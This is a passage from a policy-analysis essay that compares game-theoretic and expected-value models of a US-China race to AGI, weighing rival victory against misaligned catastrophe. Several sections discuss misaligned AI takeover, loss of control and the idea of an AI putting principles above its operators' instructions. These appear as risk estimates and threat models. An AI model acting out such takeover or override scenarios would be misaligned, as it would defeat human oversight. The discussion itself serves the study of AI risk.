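In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Root (2026) finds that sabotage may become normal instead of serving as a deterrent. In his basic game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. He then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and destabilising "wonder weapons" that AGI research might produce, each of which makes the rivalry worse. In the model of Abraham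 and colleagues, repeated play can ease the rivalry because the threat of future acceleration keeps both sides cautious, but their countries cannot attack each other's programmes. Root sees a way out only when he adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, which could give both governments a reason to cooperate in keeping the technology from spreading.

The struggle may also do damage before anyone has built AGI. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, compares the developers to passengers who crash because they are fighting over the steering wheel. In Young's model, a rival's progress directly lowers a country's security, at a rate that represents how threatened the country feels. One condition for lasting cooperation sets an upper limit on this rate, since countries that feel too threatened lose more by letting others advance than they gain from pooling knowledge. Another sets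 a lower limit, because the punishment for cheating is a loss of security, which would not deter a country that felt no threat from its rivals. Young only sketches the proof, and the limits depend on quantities that nobody has measured. But the lower limit is consistent with the treaty example above, where a country with nothing to fear from losing had less reason to keep its word.

### The same reasoning in Beijing

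Either country can be either player in these games. A strategist in Beijing can treat "rival victory" in the worked example as an American victory and conclude at v = 0.5 that China must race whatever the United States does. Statements by American officials support her reasoning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests to a foreign reader that the loser can expect little. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, similarly describes how either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops, though its recommendations are for the United States and its allies.

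The two countries need not fear each other equally. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in the worked example. The rows vary how much Americans think a Chinese victory would be worth, and the columns vary how much the Chinese think an American victory would be worth.

| | Chinese v = 0.5 | Chinese v = 0.7 | Chinese v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American v = 0.5** | 35% (both race) | 35% (both race) | 25% (only the US races) |
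| **American v = 0.7** | 35% (both race) | 10% or 35%, depending on trust | 10% (neither races) |
| **American v = 0.8** | 25% (only China races) | 10% (neither races) | 10% (neither races) |

One very fearful country is enough to start a race with a moderately fearful one. An American whose v is 0.7 would hold back if the Chinese government's v were also 0.7, but if it is 0.5, she has to expect Beijing to race, and then she should race too. The Chinese leadership's fear of an American victory therefore matters as much to her as her own fear of a Chinese one, and her government can influence it. If Washington raised China's v from 0.5 to 0.8 by convincing Beijing that China would keep its independence and a share of the benefits after an American victory, the risk in the middle row would fall from 35% to 10%. This would be difficult because a country that gained a decisive strategic advantage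 could break any promise it had made beforehand.

The corners of the table show that fear can also give a country an advantage. If Americans put v at 0.5 and the Chinese put it at 0.8, the United States races, China holds back, and the American chance of winning is 75% instead of 45%. A government might therefore want to exaggerate its fear, so that the other side gives up hope of mutual restraint and stays out of the race. But this works only if the rival would rather lose than add to the danger. If the rival's v is 0.7, the same bluff leads to a race and a 35% chance of catastrophe.

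Roussel and colleagues find a similar one-sided outcome, which they call "Subversion", when the two countries start from unequal positions. A leader that is confident of its lead and afraid of catastrophe pauses, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake and worries less about losing control. Their other three "worlds" correspond roughly to the three games above. They also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and that some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can encourage restraint, because neither side is then sure that racing would succeed.

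A government also has to guess why its rival is building AI. An American crash programme might come from fear of China or from a wish to dominate it, and the two would look alike from Beijing. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. AI may make the dilemma especially bad. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Each side can therefore overestimate how far ahead the other is.

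They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that an American push could provoke it to start. In the worked example, the case for racing depends heavily on whether it would. Suppose that China will hold back as long as the United States does. An American with a v of 0.5 gets 0.675 if the United States holds back too. If it races, she gets 0.750 if China doesn't respond and 0.488 if China joins in. Racing is therefore the worse choice for her if the chance of provoking China is above 29%. Even if she thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a misaligned catastrophe (v = 0), racing is worse if that chance is above 71%. An advocate of racing who believes that China will race in any case can set these figures aside, because they assume that American restraint would hold China back.

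## Published attempts to put numbers on both sides

Few people who compare a rival victory with a misaligned catastrophe estimate how likely or how bad each would be. The fullest attempt is a model by the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*. Racing came out ahead in the model, which surprised niplav. Writers in 2025 and 2026 put numbers on parts of the comparison, but apparently nobody has published another model that estimates how dangerous AGI would be in each country's hands, how good each victory would be, and who would win.

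### The model and its result

The post compares two options for the United States, racing to build "transformative AI" (treated here as AGI) or leaving it entirely to China. It values outcomes on a scale where extinction is 0 and AGI built by an international consortium under no time pressure is worth 1 on average, if it causes no catastrophe. The table shows the average inputs, and the last column multiplies each value by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

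| Who builds AGI first | Risk of catastrophe | Value without catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China, after the United States cedes | 15% | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

Racing leads to one of the outcomes in the first two rows, and ceding leads to the third. Racing is therefore better if the United States has more than a 38% chance of being first, because 0.38 × 0.855 + 0.62 × 0.64 is about 0.7225, the value of ceding. In the simulation, racing scores 0.754 on average and ceding scores 0.722, which implies that the United States is first about 53% of the time. The difference is about 0.03, or 3% of the value of a consortium's success.

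Multiplying the average inputs gives almost the same averages as the simulation, but the simulation also shows the spread around them. Each value is a normal distribution, and the one for a Chinese victory in a race is wide enough to give a 5% chance of something worse than extinction. China wins only some of the races, so the overall chance of such an outcome is about 2.6% with racing, compared with 2.9% with ceding. In this model, the risk of a future worse than extinction therefore gives little reason to prefer one policy over the other.

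The United States could also give up the race and try to persuade China to join a consortium. With a 10% chance of success, this scores 0.748, slightly less than racing. With a 20% chance, it scores 0.774 and beats racing. In the post, niplav concludes that the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 20%, but niplav tried only those two figures, and the two policies tie at about 12.5%. The imaginary hawk in the post finds 10% believable and 20% too high, so the lower threshold might have changed his mind.

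### Why the model rates a Chinese victory so highly

If an American victory is worth 1, these inputs put v at 0.84 in a race and 0.89 if the United States cedes. The post gives several reasons for such high figures. Extinction is probably very bad, and most of humanity's potential lies in settling the universe after long reflection, which niplav expects any government to handle poorly. The post also gives a 35% chance that Americans in charge of AGI would ignore the public and keep power for themselves. Daily life in China does not seem terrible, and niplav would not give up a tenth of a lifespan to avoid living that way.

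The post also quotes someone asking whether a person walking around Europe today would notice if Carthage had won the Punic Wars. A commenter replied that we probably would notice if Carthage had gone on to build a superhuman AI with Carthaginian values. This is a good reply because the comparison holds only if the effects of a victory fade over time, and lock-in would prevent that.

### How sensitive the result is

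Under the model's assumptions, racing adds no overall risk. With a 53% chance of being first, the average risk of catastrophe in a race is 0.53 × 10% + 0.47 × 20%, or 14.7%. The risk if the United States cedes is 15%. Racing makes a Chinese victory more dangerous but less likely, and the two effects nearly cancel. Δ is about −0.3 percentage points, so in this model anyone who prefers an American victory should race.

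The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the value at which racing and ceding tie. These thresholds follow from the average inputs in niplav's post but do not appear in it.

| Assumption | niplav's figure | Figure at which the policies tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the United States is first in a race | 53% | 38% |
| Risk if the United States is first in a race | 10% | 16% |
| Risk if China is first in a race | 20% | 28% |
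| Risk if China builds AGI without a race | 15% | 11% |
| Value of an American victory | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Value of a Chinese victory without a race | 0.85 | 0.89 |

None of these changes is large compared with the disagreements among people who study the subject. Raising both racing risks by 3.6 points would also reverse the result. One commenter thought that China without a race would be safer than the United States in one, which would put the Chinese figure below 10% and make ceding better than racing. The same commenter had built a similar rough model, in which racing looked bad unless the inputs were badly contorted, but warned that this model might contain unfair assumptions too.

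The imaginary hawk suggests replacing the normal distributions with lognormal ones, which have a long upper tail and never go below zero. This would rule out futures worse than extinction but would not change which policy scores higher if the averages stayed the same.

### The author's own estimates

The post's 10% risk is lower than niplav's personal estimate, which a footnote puts at about 55%. A later reply in the comments puts the overall risk at about 60%, mostly from futures with a race, and the risk without a race at about 45%. The reply is evidently by niplav, because it explains the post's choice of figures. The post used lower figures to represent the median reader.

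The post doesn't put niplav's personal estimates into its model, but doing so reverses the model's conclusion. Without a catastrophe, a race is worth 0.53 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.8 = 0.88 on average. A 60% risk of catastrophe lowers that to 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.35. Ceding, with a 45% risk, is worth 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.47, a third more. This is only a rough guide to what niplav should conclude, because the 45% may refer to a world in which nobody races, not one in which the United States leaves AGI to China.

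The result reverses because who wins makes so little difference to the value of the future in the model. Racing raises the average value of a future without catastrophe only from 0.85 to 0.88. That gain justifies a relative reduction of about 3.4% in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but raising the risk from 45% to 60% reduces that chance by 27%. A reader who shares niplav's opinion of China but thinks that haste is at all dangerous will usually find that racing has the lower expected value in the model.

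### Which country would be first

The model's figure of 53% is hard to defend because the model puts China one year behind but draws each country's date for AGI separately from a range of several decades. In many simulated races, one country builds AGI easily while the other needs another twenty years. If AGI proves hard to build, though, it will be hard for both. The post mentions this problem, and a commenter suggested drawing one date for the United States and then putting China a year behind it, give or take a year. niplav agreed that this was a much better way to model it.

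The correction makes the case for racing much stronger. A one-year lead with a standard deviation of one year gives the United States an 84% chance of being first, so racing is worth 0.82 instead of 0.75. The risk in an American victory would have to reach 22% instead of 16% before ceding was better. A consortium would need a 38% chance of success to justify giving up the race. With niplav's personal risk estimates, ceding still scores higher than racing, 0.47 to 0.37.

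A strategist in Beijing can use the same figures with the countries swapped, treating an American AGI as more dangerous and an American victory as worth less. In the original model, China is first 47% of the time, which is above the 38% threshold, so China should race too. With the dates corrected, China is first only 16% of the time and should cede, because racing would make an American AGI more dangerous without giving China much chance of beating it. Only the leader would then choose to race.

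### A slower American programme

Several commenters objected that the model gives the United States only two choices, racing or giving up. They said that hardly anyone who favours a pause wants to hand AGI to China, that the United States might still finish first if it slowed down, and that China might also slow down if it had less to fear. In reply, niplav accepted that there were options in between but did not know how to model them.

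The post's figures can provide a rough estimate with one extra assumption. Ceding reduces the risk from a Chinese AGI by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. If restraint also reduces the risk from an American AGI by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5%, and leaves its value at 0.95, an American victory is worth 0.879. A Chinese victory is worth 0.7225 if China also relaxes, the same as when the United States cedes, and 0.64 if China keeps racing.

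The table shows how many months of its lead the United States could give up before racing became the better policy. The first row uses the commenter's one-year lead. The other two use the eight-month and four-month leads from the earlier estimates, with a standard deviation of six months.

| Expected American lead | Chance of being first, racing | Months to give up if China slows down too | Months to give up if China keeps racing |
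|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 8 months | 91% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 75% | 4.0 | 1.3 |

A model that seemed to favour racing therefore supports giving up several months of the lead for safety, assuming those months cut the American risk by a quarter. If they cut it by less, the United States can give up fewer months. China's response matters as much as the length of the lead. The United States can give up more months with a four-month lead if China slows down than with a 12-month lead if China keeps racing.

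Another commenter argued, like Aschenbrenner, that a country with a long lead should use it to reduce risk. In reply, niplav agreed that a wider gap and a shorter time to AGI might reverse the model's result.

### How much careful work helps

One commenter accused the post of assuming its conclusion, because it says success in alignment depends mainly on the problem's difficulty and little on effort. The reply was that the model does allow for effort, since ceding lowers China's risk by five points and a consortium lowers the risk much further.

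These two allowances are hard to reconcile. The consortium's risk of 2% is a fifth of the risk from an American AGI built in a race, but ending the race lowers China's risk by only a quarter. Time explains part of the difference. In the post's estimates, the consortium takes about twenty years longer than a racing United States, while China takes only four years longer without a race. But if China's risk fell by even half without a race, to 10%, ceding would be worth 0.765 and would beat racing in the original model. After the correction for dates, China's risk would have to fall below 3.4% for ceding to beat racing.

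The twenty years that a consortium would add before AGI might have value in themselves. People who would have died in a catastrophe would gain those years of ordinary life, but people who die before AGI arrives would lose whatever it would have given them. The post mentions these effects but leaves them out of the totals because its author is unsure whether life after AGI will be better than life before it.

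### Negotiating without giving up the race

In the model, the United States can pursue a consortium only by leaving the race. A commenter who favours an international project disagreed, arguing that the United States should propose one and keep racing until China agrees, because China has less reason to negotiate if it expects no competition. The post's author replied that the analysis was aimed at people who want a unilateral halt.

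If a failed proposal would not set the United States back, making one is worthwhile however small its chance of success. If it would instead delay the United States and lower its chance of being first by five percentage points, negotiating is still better than simply racing, on the post's original figures, when the chance of a consortium is above 4.5%. The post's 20% threshold therefore applies to giving up the race, not to seeking an agreement. The possibility that one side would secretly betray the consortium would raise the threshold, and niplav suggested modelling that possibility but did not do so.

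Another objection was that the calculation treats China's behaviour as fixed when the two countries might be in a prisoner's dilemma. One commenter thought that the standard calculation gives the wrong answer when two players reason alike, since each can expect the other to do whatever it does. Another replied that Washington and Beijing are nowhere near similar enough for this to apply, and that ordinary self-interest can support cooperation when countries respond to each other over time. They didn't settle the matter, and niplav regretted not knowing how to put it into the model.

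The model also has no outcome in which nobody builds AGI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares the United States and China to runners level at the starting line who could agree to cancel the race, and it considers cancelling the obvious best choice. On niplav's scale, cancelling beats racing if a world without AGI is worth more than 0.75, or more than 0.82 after the correction for dates. Someone who expects AGI to make life many times better will value a world without it far below either threshold.

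One commenter thought the exercise was false precision and that niplav should have ranked the outcomes from best to worst. niplav pointed out that a ranking would not have been enough, because a choice between gambles also depends on how likely each outcome is. The numbers also made it easy for others to find the assumptions they rejected. For example, the argument about whether China would be safer without a race could hardly have begun if the post had said only that a Chinese victory was worse than an American one.

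### Dividing the harm of a Chinese victory

A much simpler estimate comes from the forum exchange about why a Chinese victory might be worse. One participant, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that two-fifths of the harm comes from a higher risk of misaligned AI takeover and three-fifths from a worse far future if no takeover happens.

This is a ratio, so it implies a value for v only when combined with an estimate of how much the takeover risk rises. With p and q again standing for the risk from one's own AGI and from the rival's, the harm of a rival finishing first is

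(q − p) + (1 − q)(1 − v)

The first term is the extra risk, and the second is the loss of value when there is no catastrophe. In Greenblatt's split, the second is one and a half times the first. If p is 35%, then v is about 0.88 when a Chinese victory raises the risk to 40%, 0.73 when it raises the risk to 45%, and 0.33 when it raises the risk to 55%. Someone who accepts the split and thinks Chinese developers are very careless must therefore also think that Chinese rule would be very bad.

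A similar split follows from niplav's inputs. In a race, an American victory has an expected value of 0.855 and a Chinese one 0.64, a difference of 0.215. The higher Chinese risk accounts for 0.095 of this and the lower value of Chinese rule for 0.12, or 44% and 56%. (Making the two changes in the opposite order gives 37% and 63%.) The agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because both come from the same small circle of online forums. Some of the two-fifths may also reflect the danger of a close race rather than of Chinese developers, as the comment with the split acknowledges.

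### Greenblatt's other estimates

Greenblatt, speaking with Shlegeris in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, puts the chance of misaligned AI takeover at about 35% and the chance of any catastrophic failure at about 50%. The second figure includes authoritarian takeovers and seizures of power by people who would do very bad things with the world, but excludes cases in which the new rulers turn out to be fairly reasonable.

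The other 15 percentage points are therefore an upper limit on his probability that a rival victory goes catastrophically wrong without misaligned AI. They also cover coups by Americans, so his figure for China must be lower. A different policy wouldn't necessarily eliminate either the 35% or the 15 points, and he doesn't say how racing would change them.

Unusually, he guesses that even if people keep control of AI, and countries about as democratic as France own nearly all of the universe's resources, the future would achieve only 10–20% of the best possible value. On this scale, a future ruled by an AI with some arbitrary goal counts as zero. He thinks the rest of the value would be lost because people did not think hard enough about how to use the resources, or because they disagreed.

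This could raise or lower v. If a democratic victory achieves 15% of the best possible value and a Chinese one 10%, v is 0.67, even though both fall far short of the best future. But the low figure also leaves much room for improvement. In Greenblatt's example, takeover risk is 5% and the future is otherwise worth 10% of the maximum. Raising that worth to 50% would give a slightly higher expected value even if it raised takeover risk to 80% (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, compared with 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095). He adds that this would be a terrible trade.

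The example has the same form as the forced choice between racing and losing, though it is not about China. It corresponds to a v of 0.2 and a baseline risk of 5%, for which the break-even risk is 76 points. To use it, an advocate of racing would have to argue that an American victory would be worth five times as much as a Chinese one. Greenblatt's low estimate for democracies makes that harder to argue, since on that estimate most of the possible value would be lost even if they won.

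Greenblatt comes closest to estimating Δ in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which describes several levels of effort to prevent AI takeover. He puts the risk at 7% under Plan A, the most demanding, and at 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort. In Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has only limited computing power for safety. The paper gives separate probabilities for different levels of effort, unlike a survey that asks only for the total risk.

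The 68-point difference is not Δ, however, because a country that raced could still fund a serious safety team, and a country that showed restraint might get nowhere near Plan A. The plans also assume different levels of political will, which may partly depend on how obvious the danger has become. But if restraint closed only a tenth of the gap, it would still remove 6.8 points of risk. With the inputs from the earlier examples, that would be enough to reject racing at v = 0.8 but not at v = 0.5.

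### Race models with estimated inputs

Economists usually ask how much danger society should accept in exchange for growth. Currie's draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), adds a rival to this problem. Two teams choose how much AI to use, and each unit raises consumption by about 10% and the risk of extinction by about 1 percentage point. The loser gets a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption. Currie assumes that the loser consumes 20–30% less than the winner, based on Japan, whose income per person was about 77% of America's in 1980, 35 years after its defeat.

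The table shows the results for the main example, in which the loser forgoes 30% and the leader starts with half the advantage it would need to ignore its rival. The draft prints the two survival chances as 0.67% and 0.25%, but its own formula gives 67% and 25%.

| | Growth in consumption | Chance of survival | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 100% | 6.0 |
| Best level for society | 55-fold | 67% | 6.7 |
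| Race | about a millionfold | 25% | 4.9 |

In the model, racing adds 42 points of risk and leaves people worse off than if they had never used AI, even though losing the race is not very bad. An extra dollar matters less to rich people, so a loser who gets 70% of a 55-fold increase is nearly as happy as the winner. On the scale used here, v is about 0.96.

Mild rivals end up in a dangerous race because each step looks worthwhile. At the level of AI use that is best for society, overtaking the leader would reduce the second team's chance of survival by about 1.8%, but winning would improve its future by more than 3.6%. To discourage it, the leader has to keep using more AI until both teams are so rich that winning is no longer worth the risk to the second team. The first moves would therefore pass a break-even calculation for a single step, even though the whole race lowers the chance of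 survival by 42 points.

The Japanese example makes losing look better than many Americans fear. Japan lost to a democracy that helped it rebuild, so its experience is more relevant to a Chinese strategist worried about an American victory than to an American worried about a Chinese one. Consumption also doesn't measure political freedom. In Currie's model, higher enmity makes the race more dangerous.

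In a second model, the teams divide their spending between safety and faster progress. Without any safety work the risk is 90%, and even unlimited spending leaves 9%. The leader has 1.6 times its rival's computing power, close to the AI Futures Project's estimate for the leading American company against a single Chinese national project. The leader can discourage its rival by moving faster, or by spending more on safety, which makes losing more acceptable to the rival. Currie imagines China agreeing not to overtake the United States in exchange for extra safety measures. The draft reports that the race brings AGI sooner and with more risk than society would choose, but notes that its models contain no uncertainty and assume both teams hold the same beliefs.

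In their model, Roussel and colleagues assign racing a 15% risk of catastrophe from misalignment and pausing no risk. They base the 15% mainly on survey results in which 38–51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to catastrophes such as a permanent loss of human control. They work out which values for the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control would make a pause rational, but they do not estimate either one.

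In a simplified version of the model, with a forced choice and a winner who takes everything, a 15% risk makes racing better unless a catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good (a v of 0.85). But the surveys asked about the total risk from AI, and the model uses the answer as the risk that racing adds. If a pause left a 5% risk, racing would add only 10 points, and pausing would be better only if a catastrophe were at least 8.5 times as bad as winning is good.

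## Why many comparisons may understate the misalignment term

People who favour racing often describe the choice as one between a small chance of disaster and certain subjection. Suppose v is 0.5, racing has a 10% chance of catastrophe and otherwise brings victory, and restraint hands victory to the rival. Racing is then worth 0.90 and restraint 0.50. Restraint would look better only if the risk from racing exceeded 50%.

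Now suppose a restrained country keeps a 70% chance of being first and runs a 5% risk of catastrophe, while racing gives it an 85% chance of being first and a 25% risk. Restraint is worth 0.95 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.81, and racing is worth 0.75 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5), or 0.69. Restraint is now the better choice, though the rival is as bad as before. Racing is better if its risk is below about 12.7%, so someone who thinks haste would only double the risk, from 5% to 10%, should still race.

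The figures are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on what a comparison leaves out. Critics of racing have made five arguments that the usual comparisons leave out too much. Each has a serious reply, and one partly supports the case for racing.

### A rival has to keep control too

AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep or lose control of it. Only a state that keeps control can dominate others. Anyone who is sure that China would rule the world if it built superintelligence first is therefore assuming that Chinese developers would solve the alignment problem. If they doubt that American developers would solve it, they need a reason to think Chinese developers would do better.

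Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion could make a small lead decisive but might leave no human group holding the advantage. If both countries' AGIs are equally risky and v is 0.5, finishing first instead of second is worth 0.45 when the risk is 10%, but only 0.20 when it is 60%.

However, consistency also weakens the case against racing. The first comparison above applied the 10% risk only to racing. If a Chinese AGI would be just as risky, restraint is worth 0.45 instead of 0.50, and racing wins by more. A critic who warns about an American AGI but forgets that a Chinese one could escape too is inconsistent in the same way.

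There can also be good reasons to think the two risks differ. A Chinese project might copy American safety methods, or its rulers might want something easier to build. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence in a democracy would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. An AI that only has to obey one man needs no such principles, so a dictatorship might keep control where a more scrupulous project failed. But nobody knows how to guarantee even plain obedience in a system much cleverer than its operators, and an American government in a hurry might settle for obedience too.

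### The loser shares the added risk

Racing adds misalignment risk even if the United States loses, because the race hurries the Chinese project too. In the example, racing leaves China a 15% chance of being first, and a Chinese AGI then carries the same 25% risk as an American one. Counting the risk only for American victories would raise the estimated value of racing from 0.69 to 0.71.

The mistake is larger for a country that will probably lose. A strategist in Beijing who gives China a 30% chance of being first, and counts the misalignment risk only when China wins, will value racing at 0.58 instead of the correct 0.49.

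Most countries cannot win the race. A Brazilian who thinks an American victory and a Chinese one would be equally good for her country gets nothing in return for the added risk. If she slightly prefers an American victory (v = 0.9), she should want the United States to race only if the risk would then be below 6.4%, which is 1.4 percentage points higher than under restraint.

Advocates of racing can reply that China will race anyway, so most of the danger will exist whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what, but they deny that anyone could be certain. In their view, a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and in 2025 there was still no real race to AGI. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems,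 researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open.

Suppose that if the United States holds back and China races anyway, the misalignment risk is 20% and the United States has a 60% chance of being first. Restraint is then worth 0.64, less than the 0.69 from racing. If American racing always leads China to race, racing is worth 0.69 whether or not China would have raced anyway. The United States should then race only if it is more than 68% sure that China would race regardless.

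Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, cooperation requires even less trust. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should therefore hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. They conclude that verification could make cooperation worthwhile even if it is far from perfect. But the threshold is this low only because they judge mutual racing to be almost as bad as domination by the rival.

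### The danger continues after the first AGI

Building the first AGI safely does not end the danger, as the discussion of the formula's limits mentioned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- a misaligned AGI takes over;
- people who control an aligned AGI misuse it;
- a state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- disruptions pile up until societies collapse;
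- people gradually hand power to AI systems that do what each user wants.

They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so a reason to dismiss one is little reason to dismiss the others. Alignment research alone removes only the danger of a misaligned takeover. Removing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, and faster computers don't speed up their creation.

Suppose the five dangers are independent, and racing raises the risk of each from 3% to 5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe then rises from 14.1% to 22.6%. Someone who counts only misaligned takeover would count an increase of 2 percentage points instead of 8.5. The dangers may also partly exclude one another, since AGI that is easy to control would be less likely to take over but more likely to be misused. If no two dangers could happen together, racing would add 10 points.

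However, it would be wrong to count all of this in the misalignment term. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count as catastrophic anything that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Humanity might recover from a war on that scale, so such a war should not get a value of 0, as extinction does. If the average catastrophe on the list left the world half as good as an American victory would, a percentage point of added catastrophe risk would count about half as much as a percentage point of extinction risk.

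The risk added by racing also accumulates over repeated stages of AI development. Suppose that AI passes through ten stages, each with a 1% risk of misaligned catastrophe under restraint and 3% under racing. Racing adds 2 percentage points at the first stage, but almost 17 over all ten, because the total rises from 9.6% to 26.3%. An advocate of racing can answer that the racing would stop once somebody had won. If the race lasts for three stages and the winner is then as careful as a restrained country would have been, racing adds only 5.4 points. The added risk therefore depends heavily on whether the first AGI ends the race.

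Moving slowly can also be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Bostrom's distinction between step risks, which come with each transition, and state risks, which build up while the world remains in a dangerous condition. More time to prepare can reduce a step risk, but it increases exposure to a state risk. Kreps's case for speed is about a state risk. She compares the years before AGI with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that AGI might end the uncertainty by letting governments simulate a crisis and see how the other side would probably interpret a blockade or sanctions.

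She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If uncertainty caused a 0.5% risk of major war each year, shortening the wait from 25 years to 15 would remove about 4.5 percentage points of risk. But most advocates of racing think AGI is close. If it is three years away, getting it in two removes only half a point, a reduction that even a small increase in misalignment risk could outweigh. The uncertainty might also continue after AGI arrived, since each side would still have to guess how close the other was to superintelligence. Her case also depends on openness, which racing discourages.

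### What the case for racing implies about its dangers

*The Manhattan Trap* mainly argues that the beliefs used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. For example, the more decisive an advantage superintelligence would give the winner, the stronger the motive for the side that is behind to attack first.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

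1. Its rivals have not understood what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and there is much less reason for the United States to race.
2. The American project stays secret. This is unlikely, because the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
3. The rivals think they might win, and so prefer to wait. But a race close enough to give them that hope leaves no spare time for safety.

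Espionage presents a similar problem. If China can steal the American work, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has a stronger motive to attack.

They make the same kind of argument about power at home. A few people, perhaps in one company or one part of the security services, would control a system that could defeat foreign armies. Those people could probably also use it to defeat anybody who opposed them at home, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because the project has to move fast and in secret, before the public and Congress have worked out how to supervise it.

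A higher chance that an American victory leads to dictatorship can matter more than the size of the misalignment risk. In the worked example, suppose a quarter of American victories after a race lead to a dictatorship no better than Chinese rule, compared with a tenth of American victories under restraint. Racing is then the better policy only if its risk of misaligned catastrophe is below 5.4%, instead of 12.7%. The lower threshold is barely above the 5% risk under restraint.

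Rendall and colleagues raise similar objections to Aschenbrenner, who wanted a comfortable American lead that would allow time for safety work and for an international safety regime. They think his plan assumes that China would not attack while the United States built superintelligence. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime, or overthrow its government at an acceptable cost. He also assumed that American leaders would see such a regime as an important goal, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

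One can escape the argument by denying that superintelligence would make anyone defenceless. James Fearon, writing in the RAND collection, doubts that it would allow a safe first strike or a perfect defence against nuclear missiles. The defender could use decoys, randomise its plans and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If he is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has less reason to race, because it would keep its nuclear deterrent after a Chinese victory.

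A stronger argument for racing might be about timing. Katzke and Futerman treat a rival as either aware of the stakes or unaware, but Beijing could be unaware now and become aware in three years. An American lead built in the meantime might then be very valuable, even though nobody was racing when the US began building it. But the danger of war would only be postponed, possibly until an American intelligence explosion was visibly under way.

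The other reply is to accept the dangers but argue that totalitarian rule could be permanent. A country can recover from a war, and perhaps from a coup, but not from a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence by sabotage, warns that AI surveillance could produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

This is a reason for a low v, but in the worked example, racing at a 25% risk is the better policy only if v is below about −0.16, which would make Chinese rule somewhat worse than extinction. The permanence argument also applies to an American dictator with superintelligence, who would be no easier to remove than a Chinese one, so anyone who relies on it has to take the risk of a coup more seriously too.

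Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government that cares only about its own survival would still race. The government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China builds it. It regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control, so racing is the lesser risk. But the result can change if Chinese rule has some value, v, on a scale where a loss of control is 0 and an American victory is 1. Suppose that a world without superintelligence is as good as an American victory, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. At v = 0.5, racing is only slightly better, with an expected value of 0.90 compared with 0.89 for refraining, and at v = 0.6 refraining is better.

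### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do after the United States reached AGI a year or two before China. The achievement would prove that AGI was possible and give China strong reason to build its own, using whatever it could copy or steal. The United States could sabotage Chinese projects by hacking, seek a ban and enforce it with air strikes, share the technology to appease China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. Gwern suspects that governments would choose some easy stopgap, and sees little point in winning if the rival soon catches up.

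Gwern compares this with the Manhattan Project, which continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme. By getting the bomb, the United States ensured that the Soviet Union would want one. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed attacking Moscow at once. That might have preserved the American monopoly, but the government was never going to do it. Asking the AGIs for a better plan doesn't solve the problem if the government would refuse to carry out any plan that would work.

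A one-year lead might not be enough to stop China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Theft would make a large gap hard to keep, since AI companies are still poorly protected against capable states.

Being first is therefore worth less than it seems if the winner doesn't use its lead. Suppose the winner stops the loser only half the time, and otherwise both countries end up with AGI, in a world worth 0.8. If the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, racing is better only if its risk is below 9.1%, instead of 12.7%.

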